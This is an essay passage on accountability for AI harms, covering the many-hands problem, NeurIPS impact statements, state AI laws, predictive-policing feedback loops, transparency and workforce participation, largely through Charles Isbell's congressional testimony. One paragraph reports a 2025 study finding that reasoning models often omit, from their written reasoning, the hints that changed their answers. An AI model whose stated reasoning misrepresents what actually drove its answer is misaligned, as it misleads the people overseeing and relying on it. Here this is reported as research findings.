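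The best reply is that researchers can take responsibility without predicting every use of their work. They can report what they tested and on whom, say where the method failed, and respond when users find new problems. The ACM's code takes this approach, requiring developers who can't reliably predict a system's risks to reassess them frequently in use or not deploy the system. The duty also grows with the likelihood of a particular use. PULSE's designers could not have predicted everything people would do with it, but they could have expected somebody to try it on a photograph of a Black person. The objection largely succeeds for the faster training method, whose developers have little duty beyond honest reporting.

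Another difficulty is the problem of "many hands", which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996). When many people contribute to a system, it may be impossible to say whose fault a failure is. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with Cooper, Laufer and others, applies the problem to machine learning. One group may define the task, another choose the model, a third train it and a fourth monitor it. They may also start from a model that many people at a different company have already trained.

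Statistical error makes it even easier to avoid blame. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection system with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can say that they expected every one of its mistakes. They did expect about that many, but they still have to ask whether most of the mistakes fall on patients with dark skin.

Cooper and colleagues think tracing harm through reused models is a technical challenge that people can address. They also draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relationship in which somebody must explain themselves to a forum, such as a regulator or a court, that can question them and may impose sanctions. A company officer or the official who bought the system may have to answer because of their position, even if they did not cause the harm. This is a better reply than any improvement in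 tracing, because an organisation can name the responsible person before anything goes wrong. But it weakens the case for making researchers answer individually, since the obvious person to name will often be somebody else.

The remaining objection is that whoever deploys a system controls the harm, but the clinics lacked information they needed to control the machine safely, and AECL had much of it. The Tyler clinic did make mistakes. On the day of the first overdose there, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken. But the operator had learned in training that the safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible, and staff at Yakima stopped suspecting the machine partly because AECL told them that nobody else had reported similar injuries.

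A researcher who knows that a method fails on small groups, when the parole board using it doesn't, is in the same position as AECL. Once the researcher tells the board, the board takes on more of the responsibility. But the researcher has less power than AECL to correct the problem. AECL could write to the owners of eleven machines and change every one of them, while a researcher who has published an algorithm usually can't find out who is using it and can't take it back. This is a reason to examine the risks before publication, when the researcher still has some control.

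### Impact statements and developer laws

Nature reported in *The battle for ethical AI at the world's biggest machine-learning conference* (2020) that it was unclear who should look out for bias and harm in AI research. Later that year, NeurIPS gave part of the job to authors by requiring a statement of broader impact in every paper, so the rule was in force when Isbell spoke there. In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist on which authors stated, among other things, whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. They could answer no if they gave a reason.

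Ashurst and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the impact statements from all the 2020 papers. They concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Their data show what authors were willing to write, but not whether anyone changed a method or abandoned a project as a result. Both the statement and the checklist make researchers consider the questions Isbell wanted them to ask, but only when the work is finished and they want to publish it. Isbell wanted researchers to ask these questions at the start.

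State legislatures have placed heavier duties on companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

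Like the rules for medical manufacturers in 1985, these laws make companies report serious incidents. Leveson and Turner report that after the Therac-25 accidents, J.A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute wanted people independent of the manufacturer to assess the safety of each new type of machine. The audits in Illinois partly do this. The three laws make companies responsible, as Isbell demanded, but they do little about the harms he talked about most. California's law deals with catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and a small firm that sells an unfair score to parole boards would fall outside all three laws. The laws also don't make individual researchers answer for what they publish. California's law does protect employees who report dangers, which might have helped an engineer at AECL who doubted the company's explanation of the Ontario accident.

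## Transparency, better data and wider participation as remedies

On 29 September 2022, Isbell testified about trustworthy AI to a subcommittee of the US House science committee. The official transcript is the committee's *Trustworthy AI* (2023). In his written statement, Isbell said he was concerned because people who build AI systems often can't say how their algorithms reach an answer, and because some of the answers are wrong in ways that harm people. He wrote that AI had too often automated the biases of its programmers or its data, and that this had already led to biased decisions in banking, hiring, health care and criminal justice.

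Isbell proposed making systems transparent, improving their data and bringing more people into computing. He asked Congress to fund basic research, including work on transparency and computing theory, and to support both AI education at every level and standards for responsible use. He thought two agencies could make a big difference: the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was then writing a framework for managing AI risks.

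Nothing on this list would have required companies to act. NIST's framework was voluntary, and another witness, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, said it was too early for prescriptive regulation. Isbell came closest to asking for accountability when Representative Deborah Ross asked where people should take their concerns if somebody misuses their data. He answered that government has to provide a mechanism through the legal system, because one will not come naturally from industry or education.

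### Rearrest and feedback loops

Isbell's main example was the risk assessment tool. He wrote that it predicts new arrests and convictions rather than new crimes, and that living in a heavily policed area raises the chance of rearrest, which leads to more policing there, "creating a feedback loop".

In a hypothetical example, two districts, North and South, each take in 1,000 released prisoners, and 300 in each reoffend. Police patrol North twice as heavily, so they catch 60% of reoffenders in North and 30% in South. The files therefore contain 180 rearrests in North and 90 in South. A model trained on those files would estimate the risk of reoffending at 18% in North and 9% in South, although it is 30% in both.

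Now suppose the police allocate next year's patrols in proportion to these arrests. North again gets two thirds of the patrols, the police catch 60% and 30%, and they make 180 and 90 arrests, so the false gap stays the same size. Any other starting split would also persist, because if the districts offend equally and arrests are proportional to patrols, each district's share of the arrests equals its share of the patrols.

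The gap grows only if something exaggerates it. For example, the police might concentrate on the area with the most arrests by allocating patrols in proportion to the square of each area's arrests. North would then get four times as many patrols as South. With the same total number of patrols, the police would make 216 arrests in North and 54 in South, and the next year 254 and 16.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, found another way the gap can grow. They modelled a police force as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each district. Each day somebody draws a ball to decide where an officer will go, then puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in.

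When the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting number of balls of each colour. If the urn starts with 180 balls for North and 90 for South, North's long-run share of patrols averages two thirds, when it should be a half, and falls between 61% and 72% about 95% of the time. The officer never finds out what happened in the district nobody visited, so the system can't correct for its starting point.

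The result is worse if officers find crimes even slightly more often per visit in one district. Ensign and colleagues showed that with rates of 10% and 11%, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the district with the higher rate. A simpler version of the model shows why. If the police assign patrols based only on last year's arrests, and each patrol in North yields 10% more arrests, North's lead is multiplied by 1.1 every year. A lead of two to one becomes more than five to one after ten years.

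Isbell was therefore right that arrest data can mislead the police indefinitely, but "even more policing" requires something else, such as unequal rates of discovery or an allocation rule that exaggerates differences. Discovery rates could easily differ, for example if officers in North made arrests for things that officers in South overlooked.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with arrest records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. By those estimates, the busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them. Crime reports from residents reduce the problem because they don't depend on where the police are. If these reports count as much as the officers' own discoveries, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60% of the patrols. That is much closer to 56.7%, but it assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its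 true rate.

The researchers propose throwing away some of the records from the places that police visit most. The chance of keeping a record from one district equals the other district's share of the patrols. In the invented example, the police would keep a third of North's 180 arrests and two thirds of South's 90, which leaves 60 in each. This removes the false gap without changing the model. But the researchers warn that the method may fail if discoveries don't track the true crime rate. If officers in North are quicker to make arrests, North will still look worse after the correction.

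Developers of risk assessment tools also lack data, because they learn what happens to prisoners only if a board releases them. If the board keeps people with high scores in prison, it never finds out how many of them would not have reoffended. Ensign and colleagues thought this might cause similar feedback loops in such tools, though they did not test one.

In the testimony, Isbell summed up the example with the saying "garbage in, garbage out" and wrote that an algorithm is only as good as its data. This is hard to reconcile with his keynote, in which he rejected the idea that bias comes only from data. It also oversimplifies the example, because the files may record arrests accurately. The mistake was to use rearrest as a proxy label for reoffending. Isbell was closer to his keynote position when Representative Jerry McNerney asked whether small changes in data make AI systems unstable.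 He said some are unstable, but he thought the more important and largely unexplored problem was "the way that we build the systems in the first place".

### Transparency

Isbell told the subcommittee that each algorithm's output should come with an explanation in the form "This applicant was assigned high risk because…". If the algorithm's data and decisions were also open to inspection, outside experts could check the work. People who can design an algorithm are not usually also experts in medicine or criminal justice, and he thought a judge or doctor shouldn't need a doctorate in computer science to see what programmers are doing.

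He also wrote that when things go wrong, transparency "shows exactly where and how". His own example shows that this is too strong. An inspector who opened the files for North and South would find 180 and 90 rearrests. The same figures would appear if 36% of released prisoners reoffended in North and 18% in South, and the police caught half of them in both places. The intensity of policing is a latent variable, so the inspector can't tell the two cases apart without patrol records or a measure of crime that doesn't depend on the police. Patrol records would show that the gap between North and South was false, but to find the true rate of 30%, the inspector would also need to know how many crimes the police had missed.

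A stated reason can have the same gap. "High risk because police rearrested 18% of similar people" would accurately describe what the model did, but a prisoner from North would still not learn that the police catch twice as many reoffenders there.

Some stated reasons do not accurately describe the model. Isbell conceded that modern algorithms are too complex for people to inspect by hand, so researchers need tools that turn them into "human-scaled insights". Any such summary leaves things out. Some newer AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explanation Isbell wanted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning is accurate by adding hints about the answer to questions. On average, when a model changed its answer to follow the hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the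 hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

This matters less for a parole score that adds up points for age, work history and past convictions, because its supplier can list every point exactly. That is a good reason to use simple models where somebody's freedom is at stake, provided they are accurate enough.

Representative Bill Foster said that a program that calculates credit scores from fixed data has a limited range of behaviour, but he couldn't see how anyone would explain what an agent that learns from other agents will do next. Isbell, who has spent much of his career on this kind of AI, agreed. "The problems that we're talking about are exponential," he said. "All of our solutions are linear." He compared the problem to human behaviour, which nobody fully understands or controls either, and thought people could still make progress.

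Another difficulty, raised by Elham Tabassi of NIST, is that when an AI system detects cancer, the doctor, the technician and the patient each need a different explanation. Similarly, a prisoner may want to know what would lower their parole score, while a statistician needs the score's error rates for each district.

Isbell also acknowledged that transparency can make a system easier to attack and, if it is a trade secret, easier to copy. For example, if a simple score adds up ten weighted factors, someone who can submit made-up cases and see the exact totals can work out the whole formula from eleven well-chosen cases. They need even fewer if the supplier explains each score by listing the points for each factor.

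When Representative Jake LaTurner asked about countermeasures, Isbell recommended starting with differential privacy, a method of adding carefully measured noise to calculations so that the results reveal very little about any one person in the data. It would help protect the prisoners whose records went into a score, but it wouldn't stop a competitor from copying the formula. Isbell said that developers had used little of the academic work on security, mainly because they had no incentive to. He expected that to change only if the market or government policy kept unprotected systems from being deployed.

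One way to reduce both risks is to let inspectors see a system in confidence instead of publishing it. Isbell described a partly similar approach in his written statement, in which creators call in outside experts. But then the creators decide who inspects the system, and a supplier with something to hide can choose not to call anyone. A parole board could avoid this by requiring access for independent inspectors in the contract.

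### Filling gaps in the data

Some datasets contain too little information about a group for a model to recognise it as one. For these, Isbell also suggested collecting more data on the group or adding another "learner", a second program that concentrates on identifying it.

More data would help with the kind of gap Isbell described, but not with a bad proxy label. If North and South each released 10,000 people instead of 1,000, the files would show 1,800 and 900 rearrests. Developers would be more confident in the two-to-one difference, even though it would still be false.

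Collecting more data also reduces people's privacy. Representative Randy Feenstra, who had struggled to get health data for his own dissertation, asked how to balance privacy with the need for data. Isbell said the best approach is to help people state the trade-offs explicitly and decide what balance they want. He thought that others already know more about most people than those people would like, and that this is an intrusion even though it might one day save their lives.

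A second learner reduces the data collection needed, but it makes its own mistakes, which matter most when the group is small. In the earlier example, Model A made errors for 4% of the 900 people in group 1 and 30% of the 100 people in group 2. Suppose the second learner sorts people into the two groups and is right 90% of the time for each. It will correctly place 90 people in group 2, but it will also put 90 members of group 1 there. If its mistakes are unrelated to Model A's, Model A's error rate among these 180 people will be 17%. A developer who trusted the second learner would seriously underestimate Model A's true error rate of 30% for group 2.

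Isbell saw a more general problem in that developers seem able to make a system more responsible only by making it more complex. That reduces transparency, because each added program also has to be inspected. He hoped new ideas in computing theory would help, and compared the situation to cryptography, where people wrote in code for thousands of years before anyone worked out the theory behind modern public-key methods in the 1970s. The comparison supports his request for research money, but it is less reassuring for people who have to use the systems in the meantime.

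### Participation

Isbell wrote that about 66% of technology workers were white, 20% were Asian and roughly 75% were men. He argued that people from one part of the population build products that affect everyone, and often don't realise which perspectives they lack. He said he was not accusing his colleagues of racism or misogyny. He also wanted the people who use these systems, and the people they are used on, to take part in developing them. Somebody from North might have told the developers of a risk assessment tool how often the police stop people there.

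Isbell traced part of the problem to schools. Only 35% of Georgia high schools that offered Advanced Placement (college-level) courses offered one in computer science. At the hearing, he said all citizens should understand computing well enough to use it to solve everyday problems.

At Georgia Tech, Isbell had also changed when students learn about ethics. The subject had been compulsory for computer science students for about 30 years, but most put it off until their last semester. The college made it a prerequisite for the year-long design classes that students take as juniors, so they now study it before they build a large system or take their first courses in AI and machine learning. Teachers of later courses can then ask about consequences and expect students to understand. The subcommittee's chair, Haley Stevens, asked how he assessed how well this worked, but he described only the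 change.

His other example from Georgia Tech was DataWorks, which pays adults with little technical background to clean and organise data for clients while they learn. Betsy DiSalvo, a professor of interactive computing, founded the programme, which began in January 2020 with four part-time workers, according to Georgia Tech's *Collaborative Startup Helping People in Disadvantaged Communities Learn Entry-level Data Science Skills*. By 2022, client work covered about half of its operating costs, according to DataWorks' *About Us*.

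Karki, Priest and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on DataWorks, described the programme's first four years in *A Window into DataWorks*. DataWorks hires its "Data Fellows" full-time for a year and gives them at least ten hours of training a week in spreadsheets, programming, job hunting and the critical use of data. The training in critical use is meant to help them object when a project raises ethical problems. Two former fellows went on to run the programme's daily operations.

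DataWorks employed 15 people in those four years, and none of the fellows in the early cohorts found a specialised data job afterwards. Entry-level analyst jobs often required a degree or years of experience, and many fellows had families and couldn't spend their evenings networking or building a portfolio. DataWorks responded by preparing fellows for a wider range of careers, and planned to add training in administering research grants. Karki and colleagues acknowledged that they had limited ability to evaluate the programme. The programme gave its fellows paid work and training, but it is far too small to change who builds AI systems.

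It is also unclear how much influence people gain over a model by cleaning its data. A fellow may notice that arrest records from one district look odd, but somebody else usually decides whether to use rearrest as the label. DiSalvo planned to study how the choice of people who clean the data affects the results. Isbell's argument needs that evidence, because his workforce figures show who is missing from the industry but not whether products become fairer when those people join it.

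Isbell had addressed this problem in June 2019, shortly before he became dean, in an interview with Ian Bogost for The Atlantic. "Diversity is just membership," he said. "Integration is influence, power, and partnership." He thought integration needed newcomers who are capable and confident, and established people who are willing to change. DataWorks and school programmes can help newcomers become capable and confident, but they don't make established people more willing to change.

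Bogost, who also taught at Georgia Tech, doubted that diversity alone would change much. More than 95% of Google's technical workers were white or Asian, so a few more Black engineers from Atlanta would barely alter the proportions and might become tokens. Kamau Bobb, who led diversity research at Google, told him that many people in Silicon Valley want to give others access to the industry's money and perks without changing how it works.

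Amy Webb, a New York University professor, noticed that airport scanners flagged her hair and underwired bra as possible threats, and she blamed this on the absence of people like her when the system was designed. But she thought the deeper problem was a culture that values speed and scale above everything else, and that new engineers would learn the same habits as the old ones. She preferred a federal office or consortium that would get companies to cooperate, for example on improving datasets that don't represent the public.

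Isbell answered that the industry first has to accept the economic argument for including more people and then the moral one. "Until you win the second argument, you haven't won," he told Bogost. Webb thought a moral argument was unlikely to move public companies. At the hearing three years later, Isbell made both arguments, saying that wider participation was right and also the only way for the country to compete. If Webb is right, wider participation will need outside pressure, just as transparency does. A parole board could apply some of that pressure by refusing to buy a tool unless people from the affected districts had a say in the choice of label.

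### Isbell on AI since 2023

Isbell's remarks on AI around his move from Wisconsin to Illinois were mostly about education. In June 2025 he told The Daily Illini (2025), the student newspaper, that AI is transformative but also "just computer science", which had already changed how people do things. He wanted the university to think less about the next assignment and more about the next 20 to 40 years. He cited Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate the effects of technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. He had made the same point to Congress in 2022.

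Isbell told Hays (2025), in *Next U of I chancellor talks AI, responding to Trump policies*, that AI would be central to every field, from history to medicine. He said it might help researchers discover drugs and help patients understand their own behaviour and look after themselves better, as long as people remain central to the work. Of the remedies he presented to Congress, he has kept talking most about participation. In The Daily Illini's *More than a title* (2025), he said he cares about "democratizing access to education" and to the tools that let people be productive. He did not discuss who should answer for harm in either interview.
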